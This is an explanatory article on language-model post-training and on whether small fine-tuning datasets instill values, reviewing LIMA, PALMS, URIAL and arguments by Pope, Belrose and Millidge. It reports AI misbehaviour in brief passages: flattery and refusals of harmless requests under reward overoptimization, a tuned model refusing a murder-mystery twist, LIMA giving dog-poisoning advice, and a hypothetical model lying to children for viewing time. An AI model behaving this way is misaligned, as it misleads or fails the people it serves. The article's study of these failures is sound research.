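# Small-data alignment fine-tuning and whether values are cheap to instill

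## From text predictor to assistant

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model with further training. The first phase, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training is all the training that follows, and it can be very small. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that about a thousand carefully chosen examples can turn a strong pretrained model into a capable assistant. Some writers on AI safety take this as evidence that it is easy to give an AI human values. Others reply that a thousand examples teach only an outward manner, or that almost any behavior takes little further training once a model has been pretrained. To judge between these views, one has to know what each stage of training adds to the model.

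### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual pretraining corpus at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other documents. Pretraining adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that came next in those documents. This objective does not favor answering a question over continuing the text in some other way.

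In 2022, Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, used the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old" to illustrate what was wrong with GPT-3, the company's base model. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports Leike saying that GPT-3 might well respond with more requests of the same kind, such as explaining climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike says it might instead digress into gravity and relativity. Either would be a reasonable prediction of how the text continues. On a web page, the prompt could easily belong to a list of writing exercises, where the most likely text after one exercise is another exercise.

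A model trained on a corpus of that size has seen many mentions of Apollo 11, so the problem isn't a lack of knowledge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a real example of the same problem. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

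### What post-training adds

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the three-step method that became standard and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they called labelers.

The recipe opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning when the examples show how to follow instructions. A labeler reads a prompt such as the one about the moon landing and writes a good answer by hand. The developer then resumes next-token training on pairs of this kind, with the loss

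loss = −Σ log π(next token of the answer | prompt and answer so far),

where π is the probability the model assigns and the sum runs over the tokens of the labeler's answer. Every update makes the labeler's wording a little more probable. Over many pairs the model picks up the general pattern that an answer follows a request, and the list of further writing exercises becomes an improbable continuation. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this step.

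A demonstration gives the model one good answer and no information about worse ones. Preference data supply that information by recording which of two answers a person or a model judged better. Lambert illustrates them with the moon landing again. One candidate answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing in 1969, with astronauts descending by spacecraft to collect samples. The other describes people building a special rocket, and two astronauts walking around on the moon and coming home safely. Both are accurate, but a labeler who kept the six-year-old in mind would presumably choose the second. Choosing between answers is also easier than writing one. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to a prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

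From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The model turns a difference in scores into a prediction about the labeler:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A scores one point higher, the labeler has a 73% chance of preferring it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the developer a model that can score answers no person has read. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step.

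Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the judge to work. The fine-tuned model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them in this case, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ SFT model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, lists what happens when optimization pushes too hard on that approximation: padded answers, flattery, refusals of harmless requests. Fine-tuning on demonstrations works token by token, whereas RLHF judges whole answers and also tells the model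 which ones to avoid. At the end of the process, according to Axios, InstructGPT answered the moon prompt with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see.

Since 2024 many developers have added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code, so no reward model is needed. This stage is mainly meant to improve skill in mathematics, programming and similar fields. The moon landing prompt has no checkable answer, so this stage doesn't use it.

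The developer can also replace the people who write and rank answers with an already trained model, called the teacher. This is distillation. An existing assistant writes the child's version of Apollo 11, or picks the better of two versions, and the new model learns from that. Lambert notes that much of what is still called human feedback now comes from AI. The form of the training stays the same, but the teacher's answers already reflect any demonstrations and rankings that the teacher was trained on.

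### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI suggested that the training procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new. Zhou and colleagues generalized the idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", leaving alignment to teach it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

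A "subdistribution of formats" is a subset of the kinds of text a model can produce. A base model can produce lists of exercises, forum quarrels, textbook chapters and helpful replies because its corpus contained all of them. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning makes helpful replies the default. Zhou and colleagues inferred from this hypothesis that a rather small set of examples should be enough.

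In the superficial alignment hypothesis, "alignment" has a narrow meaning. Zhou and colleagues use the word for fitting a model to end tasks and user preferences, and they collected answers in the style of a helpful assistant. Many people who work on AI safety use it for whether a system pursues good goals, including when there is no user to please, which the hypothesis does not cover. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to this wider sense when they defined an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless. They also warned that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". When the criteria conflicted, as when a user asks for something harmful, the labelers put helpfulness first in producing the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Operationalising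 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis as a claim about how little information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task, and uses "adapted" instead of "aligned" to prevent this confusion.

### From little data to cheap values

The argument that values are cheap takes the hypothesis, or the experiments behind it, and goes further. Written out, it has four steps:

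1. A small amount of data turns a base model into a good assistant.
2. A good assistant has human values.
3. The model's capabilities needed far more data.
4. So human values are cheap to instill, compared with capabilities.

People who hold that values take little fine-tuning to instill don't dispute any of these. They most need to support the second step, because the experiments measure answer quality, while the conclusion is about values.

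People who think that only outward behavior can be instilled with little data dispute step 2. They can grant that a thousand examples produce a polite and useful assistant and still deny that it has human values in the sense that matters for safety. Much of this disagreement depends on what "having a value" means, and it can mean at least three things.

A model *knows* a value if it can predict what people approve of. A reward model is nearly a pure case, because it only ranks answers, much as the labelers would. A base model may also know a good deal about values, since its training text is full of people praising and blaming one another. A model *shows* a value if it acts well on ordinary test requests, with no competing pressure. A value *governs* a model if the model still acts on it when the situation or the incentive changes.

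Truthfulness toward the six-year-old is an example. A model knows this value if it can predict that parents would object to a made-up story presented as fact. It shows the value if it gives a true explanation when asked for one. Now suppose the same model runs a children's video channel, its instructions reward it for viewing time, and a story about a faked moon landing holds children's attention longer. If it still gives the true account, and would do so with nobody checking, truthfulness governs it to some degree. A true answer to an ordinary request is weak evidence of how the model would behave on the video channel, because the ordinary request gave it no reason to lie.

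Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this gap when they tried to measure honesty. An honest model's statements match its beliefs, but the researchers had no way to read the beliefs of what they called "a big black box". They measured whether the statements were true instead, which was a sensible substitute but tests the model's output rather than its beliefs.

People who hold the remaining view, that almost everything takes little data or information to add after pretraining, dispute step 3. They object that setting a thousand polite examples against trillions of tokens of web text compares two different kinds of figure. The figure for values is marginal, covering only what is needed to add a behavior to an existing base model, while the figure for capabilities is a total that includes pretraining.

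Post-training can use far less compute than pretraining. OpenAI put the compute and data for its InstructGPT procedure at under 2% of what pretraining had used. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, Lambert gives 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, or about 5%. He expects this share to keep rising, and notes that by 2026 single experimental runs in research on scaling up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. He therefore thinks the elicitation picture fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy recipes of frontier models. R1's reinforcement learning went largely into reasoning, so the 5% is mostly compute spent on adding skill and is little evidence of how much it takes to teach a model good manners.

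Counting all the training behind values and capabilities does not make the two comparable, because pretraining contributes to both. GPT-3 learned facts about Apollo 11 and a sense of how adults talk to small children from the same tokens, and there is no obvious way to divide that training between the two. A network with no pretraining would learn neither values nor fluent English from a thousand courteous answers. Researchers can instead compare how many more examples it takes to make a given base model considerate with how many it takes to make the same model noticeably better at algebra.

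## The thousand-example experiments

Several research groups have tried the first half of that comparison by giving a base model a very small amount of data and judging its answers. LIMA, which used a thousand examples, is the best known of these experiments. An earlier one used only 80 examples and came closer to testing values. Later ones produced recognizable assistants without any training.

### Eighty answers written to express values

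GPT-3 picked up prejudices about race, gender and religion from its training text. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, tried to correct them by fine-tuning the model on a small set of answers written to express chosen values. They first picked eight subjects, including violence, health, injustice, political opinion and terrorism, and wrote a position on each, guided by US law and international human rights law. On human characteristics, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. On politics, it should be nonpartisan except where a view undermined human rights or the law.

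They then wrote 80 questions and had a professional writer answer each in 40 to 340 words. Only 10 of the questions were about subjects GPT-3 had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. The other 70 were about history, science, technology and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The researchers also edited any answers that strayed from the positions. They fine-tuned eight versions of GPT-3 on the questions and answers, with sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

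Training on good prose might make a model less offensive, whatever views the prose expressed. To check this, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, similar in length but chosen without regard to the positions. They tested every model with 40 new questions on the eight subjects. Three raters, who didn't know which model had written an answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the position. An automatic classifier estimated how likely a reader was to find the answer toxic. They also had each model complete phrases such as "She was very" 800 times and looked at the most common descriptive words.

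The raters gave the values-trained models better scores than the base and control models, and the gain was largest in the largest models. The values-trained models were also less toxic than the base models, with the control models in between. On 18 tests of arithmetic, analogies and similar skills, the largest values-trained model stayed within 3% of its base model's accuracy, and mostly within 1%. The word associations improved less evenly. For women, the top words from the base models included "Mom" and a slur, while those from the trained models included "Independent" but also "Tomboy". Some of the smaller trained models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

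PALMS is more direct evidence about values than LIMA because its raters scored the position an answer took, not how useful the answer was. The effect also extended beyond the training questions, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question among the 80 used for training. But the control was imperfect. The control models were trained on Wikipedia passages rather than answers to questions, so only the values-trained models had practiced the format of the test. Every test question also invited the model to express an attitude without giving it any reason to act against that attitude, so the raters could see whether a model expressed a value but not whether the value governed its behavior.

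Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the models were extrapolating from pretraining text that already expressed the same attitudes. They added that this text was so broad that "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" by the same method. If so, 80 answers written to express contempt would probably have instilled it about as well.

### How Zhou and colleagues built and tested LIMA

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model. They took 750 of their 1,000 examples from community websites. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories based on a given premise. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The full set contained about 750,000 tokens.

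Zhou and colleagues selected their examples strictly. From Stack Exchange they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and discarded any written in the first person. They wrote their own answers in a consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The resulting dataset had widely varied prompts but similar answers. A thousand examples is a small number, but it doesn't count the work of everyone who wrote, voted on and moderated the material they chose from.

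The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples with the ordinary supervised loss, without preference data or reinforcement learning. The model's answers got better while its predictions of unseen Stack Exchange text got worse. The researchers therefore couldn't use prediction, the usual measure of progress, to choose which version of the model to keep, so they chose by hand using 50 prompts they had set aside.

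The main test used 300 other prompts, 230 written by members of the team and 70 taken from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and marked which was better, or that neither was significantly better. Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA's answer was "either equivalent or strictly preferred" 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

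These percentages depend heavily on ties. If w is the share of prompts on which LIMA won, t the share of ties and l the share on which it lost, then

equal or preferred = w + t = 1 − l.

Raters judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which means they preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. Against Claude, they preferred LIMA's answer in 24% of cases and Claude's in 54%, and saw no significant difference in 22%. If ties are counted the same way for Claude, its answer was equal or better in 76% of cases. Without the ties, LIMA won 31% of its comparisons with Claude (24 of every 78). This is a good result for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples, but it's still a clear loss. The result against Bard is closer. Raters preferred Bard's answer in 42% of cases, and the other 58% includes both LIMA's wins and any ties.

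Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to other models' answers. They rated half excellent and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed.

To find out what made the data effective, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from each source, Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no clear difference. The comparison of sources is the weakest of the three because, as Zhou and colleagues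 acknowledge, wikiHow and Stack Exchange differ in more than the variety of their prompts. The effect of adding examples was measured only by ChatGPT's helpfulness grades, so more examples could still improve skills that those grades miss.

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had only one exchange, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model how conversations work, so it must have learned most of that from pretraining.

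LIMA did less well at refusing harmful requests. Its training set had 13 examples in which the answer partly or fully rejected such a request and explained why. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%) safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and ten prompts are too few to give a reliable rate. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user complained about a neighbor's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain the dosing. It did worse when the bad intent was implicit, which is where a model needs more than the outward form of a refusal.

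### Doubts about the comparison

Crowd workers' preferences on 300 prompts are a narrow test. Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on standard benchmarks, which use fixed sets of questions to compare models' knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness. A preference test is also poor at detecting rare failures. A chatbot that abused one user in ten might still win most comparisons, and RLHF is used in large part to prevent such failures. Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer. They gave the 30 sensitive prompts only to LIMA, so readers can't tell whether 80% was good or bad for the time. However, human judgment avoids some faults of benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data, and GPT-4 was the strongest model they could have chosen for comparison.

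The choice of opponents is another problem, because GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 each had their own pretraining, so a win or loss against them reflects the base model as well as the fine-tuning. Only one opponent shared LIMA's base model, a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on 52,000 answers written by another language model. Raters tended to prefer LIMA's answers to Alpaca's. This shows that fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully prepared examples can work better than fine-tuning on 52,000 carelessly prepared ones, but it doesn't show how LIMA would have compared with the same LLaMA model after thorough RLHF.

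The reasoning from these results to the superficial alignment hypothesis also has a gap. Zhou and colleagues expect a small set of examples to tune a model "sufficiently", but they don't define the word. LIMA supports the claim if safe answers to 80% of sensitive prompts are enough, but it is evidence against the claim if a safe model has to resist anyone who tries to misuse it.

Later work answered some of these doubts. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a newer base model, Llama-2-7B, on LIMA's thousand examples and compared it with the original on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, so the thousand examples made a large difference to the same model.

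In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's machine-written answers, without carefully selecting them. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA's thousand examples in 46.3% of comparisons, tied in 25.4% and lost in 28.3%. It also scored higher on AlpacaEval. Long answers may have an unfair advantage with such judges, and AlpacaEval measures much the same thing as the crowd workers did. Still, the result suggests that a thousand examples can be enough even when nobody has picked them for quality. It doesn't answer the questions about rare failures and misuse.

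### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their own base models. They had the tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B ranked its chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

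Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to warnings and refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Facts mostly came from tokens on which the two models agreed. For instance, in an answer about the smallest breed of dog, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first. The models disagreed most on the first few tokens and less on later ones.

Lin and colleagues see this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is good evidence that tuned models get their facts from pretraining, but changing a few tokens can still change behavior a lot. At every position, the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. Once an answer to a dangerous request starts with "Sorry", even a base model will probably carry on refusing, so a single token can determine whether the model refuses or complies. In Hewitt and colleagues'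 chess analogy, a weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

If tuning mostly changes an answer's opening and manner, a prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL. It first describes an assistant that is helpful, polite, honest and harmless and that may decline controversial requests. It then gives three questions with example answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last one expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every user, and the model's weights don't change.

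The researchers tested it on 800 ordinary prompts and 200 that asked for something harmful. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, question only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, with examples retrieved for each question | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
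| Llama-2-7B-chat, tuned with RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B, question only | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with one example | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, tuned with RLHF | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The safety column is the most relevant to values. For the retrieved examples, Lin and colleagues searched 800,000 question-and-answer pairs for the ones most like the user's question. This made the 7B model much more helpful but hardly any safer, so learning to answer in the right format does not by itself make a model decline harmful requests. The 70B model's single example was the one about renewable energy, so its prompt described a harmless assistant but did not demonstrate how to handle a harmful request. Its safety score still rose from 1.50 to 4.88. The larger base model could evidently already behave like a harmless assistant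 when prompted. Without the prompt it would just as readily do the opposite, and anyone able to edit the prompt could remove the harmlessness.

Lin and colleagues point out that the models they tested with URIAL were still weak at mathematics and programming, and they think tuning may remain necessary for tasks such as coding. Using eight examples instead of three made the 7B model safer but lowered its scores on everything else. Tuning had drawbacks too. The 70B chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently to avoid harmful content.

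### Answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues deleted the questions from LIMA's data and trained only on the answers, so nothing in the training linked an answer to a request. The answers-only version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons against the same model trained on the full data. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

The researchers explain this with a test of the base model. For each question, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer or to the answer to a different question. The base model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer 80.4% of the time, and the LIMA-trained model did so 77.4% of the time. So pretraining had already taught the model which answer belongs to which question. A base model fails to answer because it assigns an even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question. Training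 on answers alone makes answers more probable, and the model uses what it learned in pretraining to select the right one.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on data for a single narrow task. A version of Llama-2-7B trained on 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title, won 22.9% of comparisons with the LIMA-trained model. The win rate was 23.7% after training on school mathematics, 16.9% after short Python programs and 14.6% after recipes, compared with 2.4% for the base model. When users asked for something unrelated, these models mostly answered the request instead of producing a poem or a program. However, a model trained on 1,000 records of chess games answered almost everything with a chess game and won only 2.1% of comparisons. The researchers suspect this happened partly because chess games nearly always begin in one of a few ways.

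Their last experiment needed no training. They wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base model through the formula

new probability of a word = base model's probability × rules' probability / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes it gradually more likely that the answer ends, another penalizes words that have already appeared, and the third raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-trained model. When the researchers took out one rule at a time, the figure fell to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

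A win rate of 24% means the model lost about three comparisons in four, and some of the printed answers are poor. Still, three rules that contain no subject knowledge were enough to produce a model that usually attempts an answer, so the difference between a base model and a basic assistant must be very simple. But none of these experiments tested harmlessness, so they show that a crude assistant is easy to produce, not a well-behaved one. The third rule suppressed "I", "We" and "Should", among other words, because the base model tended to open refusals of perfectly good requests with them.

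Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples may not adopt the style of those examples in its other responses. The poetry model didn't answer every request with a poem. That is welcome in a chatbot, but it also means that a developer who trains a model to behave well on one kind of request can't assume the good behavior will carry over to another.

### Recovering a tuned model's answers

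If tuning only selects among things a base model could already write, it should be possible to get a tuned model's answers from the base model. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) tested this with Llama 2 and Mistral models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used 434 questions on disputed subjects, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data.

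Lake and colleagues first looked at whether tuning suppresses useful information or points of view, since tuned models give much the same answer each time while base models vary. They found little sign that it does. When a base model's answer contained something missing from the tuned model's, the extra material was usually unhelpful. On the disputed questions, the base version of Llama 2 mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly presented both sides, combining in one long answer what the base model spread over several attempts. This is arguably a change of attitude as well as format, since always presenting both sides is a different stance from answering yes.

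They then tried to reproduce the tuned model's answers by prompting the base model. For each question, they drew five answers and measured how many word stems the closest one shared with an answer from the tuned model. Because the tuned model's own answers to a question also vary, they used the average overlap between two of them as the standard. The best prompt reached 0.33 against a standard of 0.34 on the LIMA questions, and 0.31 against 0.36 on the disputed questions.

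However, that prompt included a summary of the answer the researchers wanted to reproduce, so part of the content came from the tuned model. The researchers also took the closest of five attempts. The experiment shows that the base model can produce such answers with this help, but not that it would produce them unaided. Lake and colleagues hold that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. On that view, their result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for questions of this kind.

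Their figures are less favorable to prompting alone. With URIAL, Llama-2-7B scored 4.00 for helpfulness on the disputed questions and 4.34 on the LIMA questions, while the chat version scored 4.78 and 4.94. Lin and colleagues had found the prompted base model slightly ahead. The two groups used different questions, and in the later study the chat model's answers were about twice as long as the prompted ones, which may have raised the scores GPT-4 gave them. Both groups found that a prompt closes much of the gap with full tuning, but whether it can match full tuning seems to depend on the test.

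The base models in all these experiments date from early 2024 or before. Results from newer ones are harder to interpret because, as Hewitt and colleagues note, developers increasingly mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data. If a base model has already been trained on many thousands of such exchanges, an experiment that adds a thousand more doesn't measure how much data it takes to make an assistant. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their tests on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and got similar results, including 43.7% for training on answers alone. Assistant-like text from the web may still have been in its pretraining data.

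## The view that values are cheap to instill

The experiments with a thousand examples suggest that a base model can already act as an assistant and needs little training to do so by default. Several writers on AI safety argue similarly that a model learns what people value while learning to predict text, which leaves developers little to add. Most of them wrote in 2023 and 2024, in reply to people who expected human values to be among the hardest things to give an AI. They base their arguments more on human text, children and reward models than on experiments like LIMA, and they rarely say how many examples teaching a value would take.

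### Values in the training text

In late 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose launched a website, AI Optimists, with the essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) considers this estimate far too low.

Pope and Belrose begin their argument about values with how people pass them on. Almost everyone in a society shares and understands its basic values, and children pick them up within a few years. Science and technology can grow far beyond what one person could learn because people divide the work, but each person has to learn values such as honesty for themselves. Pope and Belrose conclude that values can't be very complex and should be easy for an AI to learn. They argue that an AI that learned morality first would want to help its developers keep it moral as it became more powerful.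 They add that the language models of 2023 could already judge the morality of complicated actions, including some that only a superintelligence could carry out.

This argument depends largely on pretraining. A language model has concepts of kindness, cheating and cruelty before fine-tuning starts, so training can draw on them. Pessimists often compare AI training with natural selection, which favored humans who left many descendants, yet humans now use contraception. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a motive. Fine-tuning might still draw on the wrong concept, even though the right one is available.

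Pope and Belrose only imply that a small amount of data is enough. If values are simple and the model already represents them, a few examples should be enough to bring them out. But they infer that values are simple from how children learn them, and a child starts with human instincts and gets a few years of daily correction, which is not obviously a small amount of training. The argument also works best for the morality that nearly everyone shares, such as not killing people, and less well for disputed subjects like those in Lake and colleagues' questions.

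Pope argues more broadly that there are better ways to influence a model than a person. Parents who want an honest child control a small part of what the child sees and can only guess what its brain finds rewarding. A developer chooses all of a model's data, sets the reward for every action and can test the result in millions of situations. If an experiment goes wrong, the developer can restore the model to its earlier state and try something else. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that a mistake with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, so there would be no second try. Pope also argues that spending $50 million to control one employee would make no sense, but spending it on a model that runs in many copies could be worthwhile.

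All of this could be true even if values took a lot of data to instill. A developer who fully controls the data could use a billion examples instead of a thousand, and the model would still be far easier to shape than a child.

People with bad intentions can exert the same control. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* quotes Pope's view that AI is "ultimately a lot easier to control than people are", and reports his worry that governments or companies could use it for censorship or to lock in present values. He regards jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its training, as another example of control, in which the user has applied a method more recently than the developer. Values that can be instilled this easily, as with Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers, can also be easily replaced.

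### Judging is easier than achieving

Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that an AI's values will probably carry over to new situations more reliably than its skills. Many pessimists believe the opposite, which would mean that an AI that behaves well today could become dangerous as it grows more capable. Millidge started from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on RLHF, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers. He thinks this is true of values and skills in general, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

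His first evidence is how small reward models are. A developer often makes one by adding a single layer to a language model. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers h, and the added layer computes the reward

r = w · h + c,

which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. In Llama-2-7B the list has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer adds about 4,000 parameters to some 7 billion. If a weighted sum is enough to tell good answers from bad ones, the language model must already have computed most of what distinguishes them.

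Developers usually train the rest of the network on the preference data as well, so the added layer isn't the only part that learns the preferences. Two later results still support Millidge's view. Every language model also defines an implicit reward, which researchers can compute from the probabilities it gives to answers. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that reward models with an added layer tend to generalize better than implicit ones, especially out of distribution, even with the same data and the same language model. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built reward models with as few as 400 million parameters that rival models over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety. But a small reward model may still need many labeled comparisons, and Pan's are themselves language models, so they too depend on pretraining.

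Millidge also points out that an AI can be cautious when judging plans. If it doesn't know whether a plan would harm someone, it can assume that it would and drop the plan. Assuming the worst wouldn't help it work out how to repair an engine, because that requires exploration. Caution also has drawbacks, including refusals of harmless requests. Millidge accepts that it is often not the best policy for an agent, but thinks it sensible where the alternative is to experiment with an AI's values.

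He then appeals to results in computer science indicating that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. For example, with a list of conditions on 50 yes-or-no choices, one pass through the list can check whether a given set of choices meets them all, but finding such a set by trial could take up to 2^50 attempts, about a million billion. Judging whether a described future would be good resembles checking a solution, while bringing that future about resembles finding one. The comparison is weaker for judging a plan whose consequences nobody has described, because the judge has to work them out, which can be as hard as making the plan.

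The rest of his evidence is about people. Far more people can criticize an outcome than can produce a better one. Young children know what they want, and notice when they haven't got it, long before they can do much about it. Both observations support the claim that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. They are weaker evidence that an AI would adopt someone else's values, because children judge by their own values.

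Millidge concludes that values are fairly simple to compute and that a model learns them mostly "for free" during pretraining, where it has ample data because "humans love to discuss values". He contrasts this with how AI agents struggled in 2024 with long tasks in realistic settings. Agents have since improved a great deal, so the contrast is less striking now.

He gives no figure for how much data values require. He thinks models learn values easily because their pretraining text contains so much about them, which is almost the opposite of learning them from few examples. Small datasets could matter only after pretraining, when a developer builds on that knowledge. His evidence for that stage is that reward models work well without ever having been "the focus of serious training effort", which concerns effort and only indirectly the number of examples.

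Millidge is less confident about getting an AI to act on values than about getting it to understand them. He leaves open whose values to choose and doesn't claim to fully understand how to instill them in an agent that acts partly from learned habit and partly by planning. He also warns that a strong model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find bad answers that score well. His argument is therefore good support for the claim that capable AIs will know human values, but weaker support for the claim that they will act on them.

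### What GPT-4's answers show

Matthew Barnett makes the narrower claim that a prediction by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long studied the dangers of advanced AI, has failed. They expected trouble with the value identification problem, which is the problem of producing a function that a computer can use to find the value of any outcome. Because human values are complex, a function that left something out could give terrible outcomes a high value. In a standard illustration, a machine told to get someone's mother out of a burning building does so by blowing the building up. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

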